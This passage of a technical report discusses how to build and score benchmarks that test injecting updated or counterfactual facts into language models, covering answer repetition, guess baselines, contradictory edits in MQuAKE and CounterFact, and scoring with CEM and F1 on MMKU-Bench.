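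These figures come from requests for fiction, which leave almost everything open. Each rewriting prompt contains a different question that the new answer has to fit, so GPT-4o probably repeats countries less often than these models repeat lighthouses. Invented architects are closer to the fiction case because almost any name would fit. In every case, the builder has to count how often each answer appears in the set.

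### What reduced repetition in character names

Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested several remedies. They had 20 models and model variants write 44,782 stories in four languages, each story built around five pictograms, and extracted the characters' names. Without any remedy, the collision probability averaged 7.3%, close to that of the country example. A model's most common name accounted for more than a fifth of its characters.

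Telling the models to avoid clichéd names didn't help. The collision probability rose by 1.1 percentage points on average, which could be chance, and it rose in 13 of the 20 models. Models did no better when they reasoned before answering than when they didn't. Adding an instruction like "make the answers diverse" to a rewriting prompt therefore probably won't do much, particularly when the model can't see the other answers.

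Giving each model a banned list of its own 20 most common names worked much better, lowering the collision probability by 5.1 points. But some of the repetition moved to other names. Gemma, a Google model, used "Hemlock" 44 times. A version of Gemma that other researchers had already trained to avoid overused words used "Fitzwilliam" 51 times. Llama 3.3 had rarely named its characters, but when given a list of banned names it used "Zorvath" 78 times and "Zephyrine" 73 times.

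Such lists greatly reduced repetition in Mozo Quesada and colleagues' results, although the paper concludes that they displace repetition instead of removing it, and that the new names concentrate just as heavily as the old ones. The average collision probability fell from 7.3% to 1.6%, which is like going from 14 equally common names to about 60. These averages exclude Llama 3.3, whose result without a remedy rests on only about 30 names. Most of the remaining repetition came from new names.

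The more serious problem for a test builder is that the replacement names were often strange. The researchers looked up each name in official registers for the language of the story. Under the ban, the share of characters with a registered first name fell from 52.2% to 20.2% in English and from 42.7% to 8.7% in German. A ban on common architects could likewise make a rewriting model invent people, or choose ones so obscure that the model under test has trouble learning them.

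The most effective remedy was to keep a running count of the names used. The model first wrote the story with blanks for the names, then proposed five sets of names and gave each set a probability. A program rejected any set containing a name that made up at least 2% of the model's usual names or of those used so far in the run, then chose the most probable remaining set. This lowered the collision probability to 0.4%, and 43.7% of the English first names were still in the register.

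Most of the gain came from asking for several candidates. The collision probability fell to 0.8% even when the program ignored the count and chose among the five sets according to their stated probabilities. Without the count, however, a favourite name could persist. One Qwen model kept "Elara" as its most common name throughout a run of 209 stories, at 9% to 12% of characters, whereas using the count soon displaced it. The full method used 3.3 times as many tokens as plain story-writing, but this hardly matters for a test set because short answers take few tokens to generate.

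### Spreading the new answers

When answers come from a limited range, such as countries or architectural styles, the builder can choose from a prepared pool and keep a running count of the answers used.

1. Sort the questions by type and put each group in random order, so that the last answers available don't all go to one kind of subject.
2. For each type, list the possible answers that are reasonably well known, such as 60 countries, and set a limit on how often each may appear.
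3. For each question, have a program draw five answers at random from those still below the limit, leaving out the original answer and any others known to be true.
4. Have the rewriting model choose the one that best fits the question, or reject all five and receive a new draw.
5. Run the usual checks on the chosen answer, and add it to the count only if it passes.

Using each country at most 20 times in 1,000 questions keeps the top-answer share at or below 2% and the effective number of answers at 50 or more. This requires at least 50 usable countries, and a pool of 60 leaves some room for rejections. The random draw also makes a fixed substitution, such as always replacing Canada with Germany, less likely.

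The limits have to apply to answers as well as topics. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) studies how deeply models come to believe false facts, using a bank of 10,280 written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The bank covers 31 domains, from astronomy to weather, and is balanced across four categories, including facts that contradict common knowledge and plausible but false ones. The main training run used 1,025 of these facts, with 21 to 48 from each domain. This prevents one domain from dominating, but it doesn't limit how many facts involve the same country or person.

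Strict limits can also make the new answers less plausible. An animal that lives on sea ice fits only a few countries, so if the rewriting model has to use each country equally often, some of its choices will be absurd. It is better to let the model reject answers that don't fit, even if the spread becomes slightly uneven. Some types of question will remain easy to guess even with a perfectly even spread. A question that asks for a continent has only six possible answers once the original is excluded, so a guess will be right about 17% of the time. The builder can drop such questions or report them separately.

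No one can list every possible name of a person, plant or chemical compound. For these answers, the builder can let the rewriting model propose several candidates, count how often each is used, and add any that reaches its limit to the forbidden list. This list has to cover the whole set, whereas Kehelella and Dutta's covers a single item. A long list takes up space in every prompt, so it should contain only answers to the type of question being rewritten. The builder should also check that each proposed person or thing exists, because forbidden lists often led to invented names.

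A running count is harder to keep when many requests run at the same time, because each starts before the others have finished. If the program sends 100 questions at once with the same list, all 100 could come back with the same answer. The program can check the limits again as replies arrive and resend any question whose new answer exceeds them.

### Screening for similar facts

Counting finds repeated answers but can miss two items that state nearly the same fact. A standard way to find these is to convert each fact into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings *a* and *b* is

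cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and lower the more they diverge. When Sutradhar and Roger chose the facts for their evaluation, they accepted none with a similarity above 0.85 to any training fact. They also checked that no fact appeared in both groups under the same identifier.

This screen can't replace the count. "The copper redhorse lives in Germany" and "The architect of this church came from Germany" would probably pass because they differ in meaning, even though they share an answer. The screen may also wrongly flag two sound facts about closely related moths because they look almost identical. The right threshold depends on the program that produces the embeddings, so a builder should test 0.85 on pairs that people have already judged before adopting it.

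An updating test also needs to apply the screen between different questions, rather than between the injection item and the test item for one question. Those two items are supposed to express the same fact, so the screen would reject every sound pair. Between questions, it can find, for example, two that both ask who designed the same church. If their new answers differ, the set contradicts itself, and if they agree, a model that learns one answer also learns the other.

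### Measuring the guess baseline

The spread of the answers shows how well some simple guessing strategies would do, but a model may find patterns that nobody thought to count. The two controls below, which are this report's own suggestions, measure guessing directly.

The tester trains the model on the new answers to half the questions, then tests it on the other half. The split is random, except that all questions about one subject stay in the same half, and the tester uses similarity screening to remove near-duplicates between the halves. The model hasn't been taught any of the new answers in the second half, so its score for new answers there is the guess baseline.

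Suppose the model gives the new answer to 50% of the test items from the half it trained on and 15% of those from the other half. If it guesses whenever it hasn't learned an item, and its guesses succeed equally often in both halves, its score *s* depends on the share it has learned, *k*, and the guess baseline, *g*:

*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, so *k* = (*s* − *g*) / (1 − *g*).

Here *k* is 0.35 / 0.85, or about 41%. With 500 items in the second half, the 15% is accurate to within about three percentage points. Training a fresh copy of the model on the second half and testing it on the first gives another estimate, and together the two runs test every item.

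The baseline depends on the injection method as well as the test set, so each method needs its own baseline run. Fine-tuning on thousands of items gives a model many chances to learn the pattern they share, while an editing method that changes one fact at a time may not pick it up. For a method that supplies text with the question, the tester can supply facts about other subjects and see whether the model copies their answers.

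The same run also tests specificity. The model should still give the original answers in the second half, since nothing has replaced them. If it stops answering "Canada" for animals in that half, the injection has damaged its knowledge of habitats in general.

Such a baseline could change the interpretation of one of MMKU-Bench's main results. After full fine-tuning, InternVL2.5-8B gave the correct answer to 35.2% of the updates but only 17.4% of the unknown items, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed a similar gap. Fu and colleagues conclude that models adapt more easily to updates because they can build on what they already know about the subject. But the gap could also arise if the new answers to the updates were easier to guess. Ease of guessing could also explain differences within the updates, where InternVL2.5-8B scored 42.9% on architecture and 32.7% on biology. The paper reports no guess baseline,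 so its results can't separate the two explanations.

The wrong answer "South America" in the habitat example is another hint that the model had learned only what kind of answer to expect. Such a model might well name a common place that was neither the old habitat nor the new one. One example can't establish this, but a tester could check whether wrong replies across the set tend to be the new answers to other questions.

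Before injecting the new answers, the tester gives the model each question with its original answer, asks for a believable wrong answer of the same kind, and counts how often the reply matches the new answer. If 12% match, a model that learned only to avoid the original answers could score about 12% without learning any new facts. This control needs no training, only one short request per question. Repeating it a few times with some randomness gives a steadier figure.

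This control can detect wrong answers that GPT-4o and the model under test both give to particular questions. Training on half the items can miss these answers if they are rare across the set. Some matches will occur only because both models often give the same few answers. If the untouched model answers "Germany" to half of the country questions, regardless of the animal, and Germany is the new answer to 20% of them, those replies alone produce a match rate of about 10%. A much higher rate means that the two models share wrong answers to individual questions.

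The builder can replace the new answers that match and rerun the control. Anyone who later tests a new model should also rerun the control and report scores with and without the matching items.

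## Preparing training and test versions without leaks or contradictions

The injection item and the test item for a question are about the same fact. If they are too similar, a model can pass by repeating a sentence from its training. The builder also has to compare items across the set, because one item's new answer can make another item's expected answer wrong.

### Why the wording has to change

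Suppose the injection item pairs the question "In which country does this animal live?" with the answer "Germany". Fine-tuning on it makes the model more likely to produce "Germany" after those exact words. If the test question repeats them, a correct answer may show only that the model has learned to continue that text.

Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, updated Llama-3.1-8B with about 2,200 facts from CounterFact and tested it with both the training wording and new wordings. F-Learning makes the model forget the old answer before teaching it the new one. CoRSA, their own method, trains the model to prefer the new answer to the old one and is designed to find parameters that still work when changed slightly.

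| Method | Correct with training wording | Correct with new wording |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 98.7% | 49.3% |
| MEMIT | 92.5% | 47.0% |
| F-Learning | 98.1% | 51.9% |
| CoRSA | 98.4% | 66.3% |

LoRA scores highest on questions that keep the training wording, with CoRSA within a point of it, but CoRSA leads by at least 14 points when the questions are reworded. A test that reused the training questions would not have shown this main difference between the methods. LoRA's drop on reworded questions was even larger with a smaller model, Qwen-3-4B, which fell from 97.8% to 25.3%.

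### Rewording without changing the question

The MMKU-Bench paraphrasing prompt has four rules:

1. The new question must have exactly the same meaning.
2. Its wording and sentence structure must differ substantially.
3. Replacing words with synonyms isn't enough, and the result must read naturally.
4. The rewriter must not add, remove or infer any information.

Rules 2 and 3 exclude "In what country does this animal live?", which is almost the original question. Rules 1 and 4 exclude "Where does this animal live?", because "in pine forests" would then be a correct answer. Short questions are hard to reword without breaking one of these rules. "Which country is this animal native to?" can have a different answer from the original, because an introduced species may live in a country where it isn't native.

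Language models sometimes leave out information when they word questions. In *MQuAKE*, GPT-3.5 wrote three versions of each multi-step question from a chain of facts. For *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) checked a sample of 3,000 questions and found 672 where all three versions left something out. One question was meant to be about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but all three versions were about Mohler's own religion. The researchers found these cases by listing synonyms for each relation and flagging questions that used none of them. Llama 3.1 405B then rewrote the questions, and people corrected the few that still failed.

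The questions in MMKU-Bench are simpler, so a builder can ask a language model whether any answer would be right for one wording and wrong for the other. Writing several test wordings also helps, since a model may pass one by luck. MQuAKE counts a question as correct if the model answers any of its three versions correctly, which is generous. A model with an independent 50% chance on each version would pass 87.5% of the time, while averaging the three results would give 50%.

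### Using a second picture

A model can also memorise a question's picture, so Fu and colleagues chose two pictures per item. They compared candidates with CLIP, a model that turns pictures into embeddings, and discarded those whose cosine similarity was above 0.9 or below 0.7. The upper limit removes near-copies, such as two crops of one photograph, and the lower limit removes pictures that probably show something else.

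The updates use 12,506 injection pictures and 12,571 test pictures. These add up to the 25,077 different pictures in this half of the set, so no picture is used for both purposes. But there are about 13,500 updates, so roughly 1,000 reuse another update's injection picture. Some subjects therefore probably have several questions, and one update's test picture could closely resemble another's injection picture. The builder should compare all of a subject's injection pictures with all its test pictures, not just the two in each update.

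The similarity limits don't ensure that both pictures show the right subject, because photographs of two related moths may be more alike than two photographs of the same moth. The lower limit may also remove correct but difficult pairs, such as a butterfly and its caterpillar, or the outside and inside of a church. Users will give a model such pictures, so the test may overstate how well an update carries over to them.

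### Making a text-only version

To make each item's text-only version, Fu and colleagues had GPT-4o name the subject using its Wikipedia article title, so "this flower" became *Nymphaea nouchali*, a water lily. GPT-4o also had to remove phrases such as "in the image" and otherwise keep the meaning the same. Both the injection and test items have text-only versions, so a tester can teach a fact with a picture and test it in text, or the reverse, as a later section describes.

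A text-only test can help explain why a model fails a question that uses a picture. If the model answers "Germany" when given the animal's name but not when given its picture, it has learned the new answer but may not recognise the animal.

The name and the picture aren't equally informative, though. A model may recognise a water lily without knowing its Latin name, and "St Mary's Church" could refer to any of hundreds of buildings. The known-answer filter used questions with pictures, so a model that passed it may not give the original answer when the question is text-only. The builder should rerun the filter on the text-only version before any injection.

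| Change between injection and test | What a correct reply rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | The model only completes one memorised sentence | It relies on one photograph |
| New picture | The model relies on one photograph | It links the subject's appearance and this kind of question to the answer |
| Name instead of picture | The model relies on the subject's appearance | It links the name and this kind of question to the answer |

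These changes don't alter the question's meaning or its answer, so a model could answer all three versions correctly by learning only to associate this animal and the word "country" with "Germany".

### Edits that contradict each other

The simplest contradiction occurs when two items give the same subject and relation different new answers. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, which introduced MEMIT, state a rule against this. If each edit consists of a subject *s*, a relation *r* and a new object *o*, no two edits *i* and *j* may have

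*sᵢ* = *sⱼ*, *rᵢ* = *rⱼ* and *oᵢ* ≠ *oⱼ*.

For example, if one edit changes Michael Jordan's sport to baseball, no other edit can change it to football. The researchers removed the facts in CounterFact that broke this rule before injecting up to 10,000 edits at once. Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) use this filtered version in *K-Edit*, where they call it MultiCounterFact and describe it as having no duplicate edits for any subject and relation.

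The rule doesn't catch indirect conflicts, in which an edit changes a fact that another question depends on. These are common in MQuAKE, whose questions combine two to four facts. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *DeepEdit* that edits belonging to other questions made 998 of the expected answers wrong in MQuAKE-3K, the 3,000-question sample that most researchers use. They removed these questions and released the other 2,002 as MQuAKE-2002. The remaining questions combine 2.7 facts on average, down from 3.0, probably because a question that depends on more facts is more likely to be affected by another edit.

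Zhong and colleagues found the same 998 conflicts and a second kind that affects even more questions. The second kind occurs when a tester injects the edits for only some of the questions and uses the rest to check that other answers stay the same. Many of the remaining questions depend on facts that the tester has changed. For example, one edit makes the actor Kamal Haasan a citizen of the United States, and another question asks for the continent of his country of citizenship. After that edit, the correct answer is North America, but the stored answer is still Asia.

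| Questions whose edits are injected | Edited questions with a wrong expected answer | Unedited questions with a wrong expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 2,013 |
| 1,000 | 265 | 1,772 |
| 2,000 | 619 | 910 |
| 3,000 | 998 | 0 |

The last column didn't affect tests that followed the original MQuAKE procedure, which scored only the edited questions. But Zhong and colleagues argue that testers should score both edited and unedited questions, since a method can score well on the edited ones while also applying its edits to questions they shouldn't affect. The sample also contained four duplicates and three questions with directly conflicting edits, which made the Ford Mustang a product of both Nintendo and Fiat.

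In the part of MQuAKE that uses real changes, only one of 1,868 questions conflicted with another question's edit when all the edits were applied together. Real changes tend to be consistent because they all happened in the same world, but a builder who invents changes has to check that they don't contradict each other.

Correcting the faults widened the gap between two methods. With 1,000 questions edited, the accuracy of MeLLo, the method published with MQuAKE, rose only from 14.4% to 14.6%. The accuracy of GWalk, which Zhong and colleagues developed themselves, rose from 36.1% to 57.4%. The faulty answers had mostly lowered GWalk's score, since MeLLo would have failed many of those questions anyway.

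### Finding the conflicts

A builder can look for both kinds of conflict before running a test:

1. Give every item a key made of its subject and relation, such as "copper redhorse, country". Use standard identifiers for the subjects, so that two names for one animal don't produce two keys.
2. Keep only one item for each key. Zhong and colleagues instead changed the less common of two conflicting answers to match the more common one, but a builder with a large pool can simply drop the extra items.
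3. List all the new facts about each subject and ask a language model whether they can be true together. "Country: Germany" and "continent: Africa" have different keys but still conflict.
4. Trace shared entities by looking for answers that are also the subjects of other items. Work out each expected answer again with all the edits in place, using the edited version of a fact wherever there is one.
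5. Test a sample of items one edit at a time, restoring the model after each, and then test the whole set with all the edits at once.

Three linked facts from MQuAKE show why the fourth step is necessary. The games company Housemarque has its headquarters in Helsinki, the official language of Helsinki is Finnish, and the creator of Finnish is recorded as Mikael Agricola. One item changes the language of Helsinki to Black Speech, which J. R. R. Tolkien invented. Another changes the creator of Finnish to William Shakespeare and asks who created the official language of the city where Housemarque has its headquarters, with Shakespeare as the expected answer.

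The two edits have different keys, so the duplicate check finds nothing. With both edits in place, the chain goes from Housemarque to Helsinki, then to Black Speech and finally to Tolkien. The stored answer is right when the tester makes only the second edit but wrong when the tester makes both.

| Question | Language edit only | Creator edit only | Both edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is Housemarque's headquarters? | Helsinki | Helsinki | Helsinki |
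| What is the official language of Helsinki? | Black Speech | Finnish | Black Speech |
| Who created Finnish? | Agricola | Shakespeare | Shakespeare |
| Who created the official language of Housemarque's headquarters city? | Tolkien | Shakespeare | Tolkien |

The builder can drop one of the items or store a separate expected answer for each test. Zhong and colleagues kept every question and, when testing each one, hid the edits that conflicted with it. This works only for methods that store edits outside the model, because an edit to the model's parameters can't be hidden temporarily. For other methods, they selected 6,334 questions without conflicts from the corrected full set of 9,171. Of the selected questions, 9% combine four facts, compared with 19% of the full set, so the selection is also easier in one respect.

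Testing a method with one edit at a time and with all edits at once shows how much the number of edits hurts its performance. On MultiCounterFact, Markowitz and colleagues report that ROME's overall score fell from 91.9 with single edits to 60.3 with 1,000 at once, while MEMIT's fell only from 91.6 to 90.5. The set has no direct conflicts, so such conflicts can't explain ROME's drop. If the set contradicted itself, a tester couldn't tell whether the method or the expected answers caused the drop.

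The keys also help separate training data from test data for methods that need their own training. PokeMQA, for example, trains helper models on MQuAKE questions. On edited questions in the 6,334-question set, it scored 30.8% on the training part and 3.3% on the test part with one model. GWalk, which doesn't train on the questions, scored 62.1% and 44.6%. The test part was therefore harder, but probably not by enough to explain all of PokeMQA's drop.

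Without keys, it can be unclear even which questions a split contains. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) describes its 3,000 MQuAKE test questions as separate from the larger MQuAKE-CF, but Zhong and colleagues describe them as a subset of it.

### Choosing control items

Control items measure specificity, so their answers should stay the same after the injection. Unrelated questions can reveal widespread damage, but only if the model could answer them beforehand. In the zsRE test by Meng and colleagues, the unedited GPT-J got only 27.0% of the unrelated questions right. After 10,000 edits, ROME lowered this to 0.9%, a clear failure, but fine-tuning lowered it only to 24.1%.

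Near neighbours, which share the edited subject's original answer, are a more sensitive check, as the Pierre Curie edit showed. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, CounterFact might include a question about the Louvre, where the answer must still be Paris. For the habitat question, the neighbours are other animals that live in Canada.

A neighbour must pass the known-answer filter, and no other item may edit it. In a set that moves many Canadian animals at once, the builder therefore has to reserve some of them as controls before writing the new answers. The builder can then easily use the keys to check that none of the reserved facts has changed.

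The builder should also include other facts about the edited subject, such as the animal's family, to check whether the injection overwrites more than the habitat. For multi-step questions, the unedited links can provide this check. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) scores the edited link, the unedited link and the full two-step question separately. In the Helsinki example, if the model no longer answers that Housemarque is in Helsinki, it has lost a fact that neither edit should have changed.

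MMKU-Bench measures side effects with 11 general benchmarks, which cover skills such as mathematics and reading text in pictures. Nguyen and colleagues also used a general test, the broad multiple-choice exam MMLU. Llama's score on it fell by only about one point after the CounterFact updates with LoRA. Neither approach can show whether the model now places the other Canadian animals in Germany too. To check this, the tester has to ask about those animals and count the replies that contain "Germany" separately from other wrong answers.

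## Scoring the answers and reading the results

After a model receives the new answers, the tester gives it the test items and scores its replies. The choice of scoring rule can change the conclusion. On MMKU-Bench, two common rules lead to different conclusions about whether updates or unknown facts are easier to learn.

### Searching for the answer and counting shared words

Fu and colleagues use two measures. Cover exact match, or CEM, checks whether the reply contains the expected answer. If *Y* is the expected answer and *Ŷ* is the reply, then

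CEM = 1 if *Y* ⊆ *Ŷ*, and 0 otherwise.

Searching the replies for the new answer gives the correct rate. Searching the same replies for the original answer gives the outdated rate.

The second measure, F1, depends on how many words the reply shares with the expected answer. Let *W(Y)* and *W(Ŷ)* be the sets of different words in each, and let *U* be the number of words in both sets. Precision, *P*, is the share of the reply's words that belong to the answer, and recall, *R*, is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reply:

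*P* = *U* / |*W(Ŷ)*|, *R* = *U* / |*W(Y)*|, F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Suppose the expected answer is "Germany" and the model replies, "This animal lives in the forests and river valleys of southern Germany." The reply contains the answer, so CEM is 1. Only one of its twelve words is in the answer, so *P* is 1/12, *R* is 1, and F1 is 2/13, or about 0.15. In general, a reply of *n* different words that contains the correct one-word answer has an F1 of 2/(*n* + 1), so a longer reply scores lower even if all of it is true.

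| Expected answer | Reply | CEM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Germany | 1 | 1.00 |
| Germany | This animal lives in the forests and river valleys of southern Germany | 1 | 0.15 |
| Germany | It does not live in Germany | 1 | 0.29 |
| New Zealand | New Caledonia | 0 | 0.50 |

CEM counts a reply as correct even if it denies the expected answer, and F1 gives the wrong country a higher score than a correct sentence. CEM is still the better main measure for short answers, because F1 depends so heavily on the length of the reply. After full fine-tuning, for example, InternVL2.5-8B had a correct rate of 35.19% on the updates but an average F1 of only 11.16 out of 100. Even if all its wrong replies scored zero, its correct replies averaged only about 32. A one-word answer in a five-word reply gets about that score.

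F1 is still useful for finding near misses. When Fu and colleagues gave InternVL a text containing the right answer for each unknown fact, it had a correct rate of 76.03% and an average F1 of 86.55. Even if every correct reply had a perfect F1, the other 24% must have averaged about 44. Many of the replies that CEM rejected therefore had some of the right words, and some may have been right in a different form, such as a date written in another order. A tester should read a sample of the replies that have a high F1 but fail CEM.

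### Why the outdated rate belongs beside the correct rate

A reply can contain the new answer, the original answer, both or neither. If *C* is the correct rate, *O* is the outdated rate and *B* is the share of replies that contain both answers, then the share that contain neither is

1 − *C* − *O* + *B*.

Fu and colleagues report *C* and *O* but not *B*. Since *B* can't be negative or larger than the smaller of the two rates, their figures still give a range for the share of replies that contain neither answer. Full fine-tuning of InternVL produced the new answer in 35.19% of replies and the original in 5.53%, so between 59% and 65% contained neither. In most cases, then, the model had stopped giving the old answer but did not give the new one, and a reader who saw only the outdated rate would wrongly conclude that the update had almost completely succeeded.

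The editing method WISE showed the opposite pattern, with 6.06% of its replies correct and 39.45% outdated. At least 54% contained neither the new answer nor the old one, so WISE did not simply leave the old knowledge in place.

Someone needs to read the replies that contain both the old and new answers, because only some are failures. Li and colleagues give examples of both kinds in their work on self-refutation, described in an earlier section. One edited model replied that cricket was created in Australia, the new answer, and then that it was actually created in England. Another replied that Nicola Sturgeon had resigned as Scotland's first minister and that Humza Yousaf, the new answer, had succeeded her. A text search counts each reply as both correct and outdated, although only the second is a successful update.

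In MMKU-Bench this can't matter much for full fine-tuning, since no more than 5.53% of InternVL's replies contain both answers. It matters more when replies are long. Li and colleagues asked models to think step by step. Among the edits where Llama-3.1-8B first asserted the new answer to a direct question, it went on to refute that answer in 4.1% to 29.3%, depending on the editing method.

### The MMKU-Bench results

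Fu and colleagues compared four families of methods. The simplest gives the model the question along with a text containing the right answer. Fine-tuning either trains all the parameters or uses LoRA. Preference training (CPO, ORPO and SimPO) trains the model to prefer the new answer to the original or to another wrong one. The two editing methods are GRACE, which stores edits in a separate memory, and WISE, which keeps edited parameters apart from the original ones.

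Each cell lists the percentage for InternVL2.5-8B first and Qwen2.5-VL-7B second. The values in the column for neither answer are minimums, calculated from the two columns before it.

| Method | Updates: new answer | Updates: original answer | Updates: neither | Unknown facts: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | – | 100 / 100 | – | 5.0 / 5.2 |
| Text supplied | 67.0 / 69.4 | 6.5 / 5.0 | 26.5 / 25.6 | 76.0 / 79.4 |
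| Full fine-tuning | 35.2 / 38.4 | 5.5 / 6.1 | 59.3 / 55.5 | 17.4 / 18.2 |
| LoRA | 29.5 / 31.5 | 7.7 / 8.5 | 62.7 / 60.0 | 12.7 / 11.2 |
| CPO | 33.4 / 36.7 | 4.0 / 4.7 | 62.7 / 58.6 | 16.8 / 18.5 |
| ORPO | 35.2 / 33.6 | 4.9 / 6.0 | 60.0 / 60.4 | 17.7 / 15.1 |
| SimPO | 33.2 / 36.7 | 3.9 / 4.9 | 62.9 / 58.4 | 17.4 / 18.2 |
| GRACE | 0.6 / 0.7 | 30.2 / 31.9 | 69.2 / 67.4 | 0.3 / 0.3 |
| WISE | 6.1 / 5.9 | 39.5 / 45.7 | 54.5 / 48.4 | 6.5 / 6.1 |

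Supplying the text worked best, but InternVL still missed a third of the updates even though the text contained the answer. Fu and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the text and the model's existing knowledge. If so, the conflict seldom led the model to repeat the old answer, which appeared in only 6.5% of replies.

Preference training lowered the outdated rate by only 0.1 to 1.6 points compared with full fine-tuning, even though it trains directly against the original answers. None of the three variants taught either model more new answers than full fine-tuning did.

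The editing methods taught the models very little. Fu and colleagues attribute this to scale, because such methods usually target single edits and seldom support more than about 3,000 in a row, while this set has about 13,500 updates. *MINED* (2026), a test of time-sensitive knowledge about pictures, gives this explanation some support, since it found editing effective when testers made one edit at a time. But in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) also made single edits, to text-only models. Under realistic scoring, GRACE succeeded on only 1% to 2% of their new question set and WISE on 2% to 22%, depending on the model. Their scoring was stricter than CEM, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but scale is probably not the only cause.

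GRACE's outdated rate, about 30%, is also oddly low. The method hardly changes a model's parameters, and Fu and colleagues say that its edits almost never carry over to new wordings, so a model using it should still give the original answer to most test items. As with WISE, the edits may have disrupted other replies, or the unmodified models may not reliably give the original answers to the test items. In the second case, the true starting point is well below 100%, and full fine-tuning removed fewer old answers than the table suggests.

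### What the injections cost in general ability

The table shows six of the 11 general benchmarks for full fine-tuning. Each cell gives the score before injection, after the updates and after the unknown facts. MME scores are point totals, so they are much higher than the others.

| Benchmark | Main skill | InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME | General understanding of pictures | 1688 / 499 / 1091 | 1692 / 394 / 1163 |
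| MMBench | General understanding of pictures | 82.4 / 74.0 / 76.1 | 82.2 / 30.3 / 72.5 |
| OCRBench | Reading text in pictures | 88.7 / 64.4 / 69.1 | 88.4 / 64.0 / 75.9 |
| ScienceQA | School science | 98.4 / 95.3 / 97.5 | 88.7 / 59.0 / 83.3 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with pictures | 68.9 / 49.5 / 59.7 | 69.1 / 47.4 / 58.7 |
| POPE | Not naming absent objects | 89.6 / 49.9 / 82.9 | 86.4 / 61.8 / 75.6 |

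Training on updates did more damage than training on unknown facts on all 11 benchmarks for InternVL. For Qwen, it did more damage on 10 and tied on the other. There were only about 10% more updates than unknown facts, and the training settings were the same, so the amount of training is unlikely to explain the gap. Fu and colleagues suggest that new answers conflict with stored ones and force the model to reorganise what it has learned.

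*In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation with a more controlled experiment. The researchers taught a small GPT-2 model 2,000 facts and then trained it further on 1,000 others. The model still recalled about 93% of the original 2,000 when the later facts contradicted nothing it had learned. When they did contradict something, its recall of unrelated facts fell sharply, to below 60% with as few as 10 to 100 contradictions. The researchers gave both kinds of fact the same form. To create a fact that no model could know, for example, they changed "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French" to "Sylvan Myrthil's mother tongue is Sylvan". They found the same tendency in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but all three models are old, small and text-only.

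Some of the lost points may reflect a change in how the models reply. A model trained for six passes on short factual answers may stop following a benchmark's instructions. Qwen's score on MIA-Bench, which tests instruction-following, fell from 80.4 to 56.7 after the updates. Reading the failed replies would show whether the model had lost the skill being tested or had only stopped answering in the required format.

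Fu and colleagues conclude that LoRA causes less damage than full fine-tuning on most benchmarks. This is true of InternVL, which scored higher with LoRA on nine of the 11 benchmarks after the updates. But Qwen scored lower with LoRA on six, including MMBench, where it scored 9.1 compared with 30.3 for full fine-tuning. WISE preserved nearly all of both models' abilities, but a method that did nothing would preserve all of them, so readers need to consider these results alongside the correct rate.

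### Are updates easier to learn than unknown facts?

After full fine-tuning, InternVL scored 35.19% on updates and 17.44% on unknown facts. Fu and colleagues attribute the gap to prior knowledge, but the two halves of the set also differ in several other ways, so the comparison can't show what caused the gap.

One difference between the two halves is whether the model already recognises the subject. To pass the known-answer filter, a model usually had to identify the animal or building from a picture. Many subjects in the other half are new, so the model has to learn what each one looks like from a single injection picture and then recognise it in another. This might explain the whole gap, even if already having an answer to the question gave the model no advantage.

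The two halves also differ in topic and in the origin of their questions, since GPT-4o wrote those about unknown facts. Correct rates ranged from 33% to 43% across four subject areas in the updates and from 15% to 17% across four in the unknown facts, but the areas don't match. Some of the finer types, including churches, bridges, museums and birds, occur in both halves, which allows a partial check. If the gap shrank within those types, topic would explain part of it.

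The answers also differ. The unknown half includes many questions about people, films and sporting events, so more of its answers are probably names and dates of several words, and CEM gives no credit for a partial date. In one published example, models gave only part of a game's release date or shifted it. The format can't be the whole explanation, because InternVL produced 76% of these answers in an acceptable form when it had the text, but long answers may still be harder to recall from memory. The new answers to the updates may also be easier to guess, as an earlier section explains.

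Other measures reverse the result. After full fine-tuning, InternVL's F1 was 11.16 on the updates and 14.38 on the unknown facts, and every other form of fine-tuning and preference training showed the same reversal on both models. This doesn't show that unknown facts are easier, because InternVL's F1 on them was already 11.97 before any injection, and fine-tuning added only 2.4 points. Scores are also higher on unknown facts when the tester supplies the text and in the multiple-choice results.

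Evidence from other experiments is mixed. Rosati and colleagues found that fine-tuning did better when an edit corrected a mistake than when it added a new fact, which fits the view that an existing answer helps. But when Clemente and colleagues fine-tuned whole models, the models needed twice as many passes through the data to learn contradictory facts as to learn unfamiliar ones.

To isolate the effect of an earlier answer, a tester could let chance decide which facts have one:

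1. Choose facts that the model can't know, all with the same kinds of subject, question and answer.
2. Teach the model an original answer for a random half of them. For the other half, teach a different fact about each subject, so that all the subjects are equally familiar.
3. Confirm that the model gives the original answers in the first half and has no answer in the second.
4. Inject new answers for both halves, drawn from the same pool.
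5. Compare the correct rates after allowing for each half's guess baseline.

Any reliable difference would then come from the model having learned an earlier answer. The weakness is that an answer the model learned in recent fine-tuning may be easier to replace than one it has read thousands of times.

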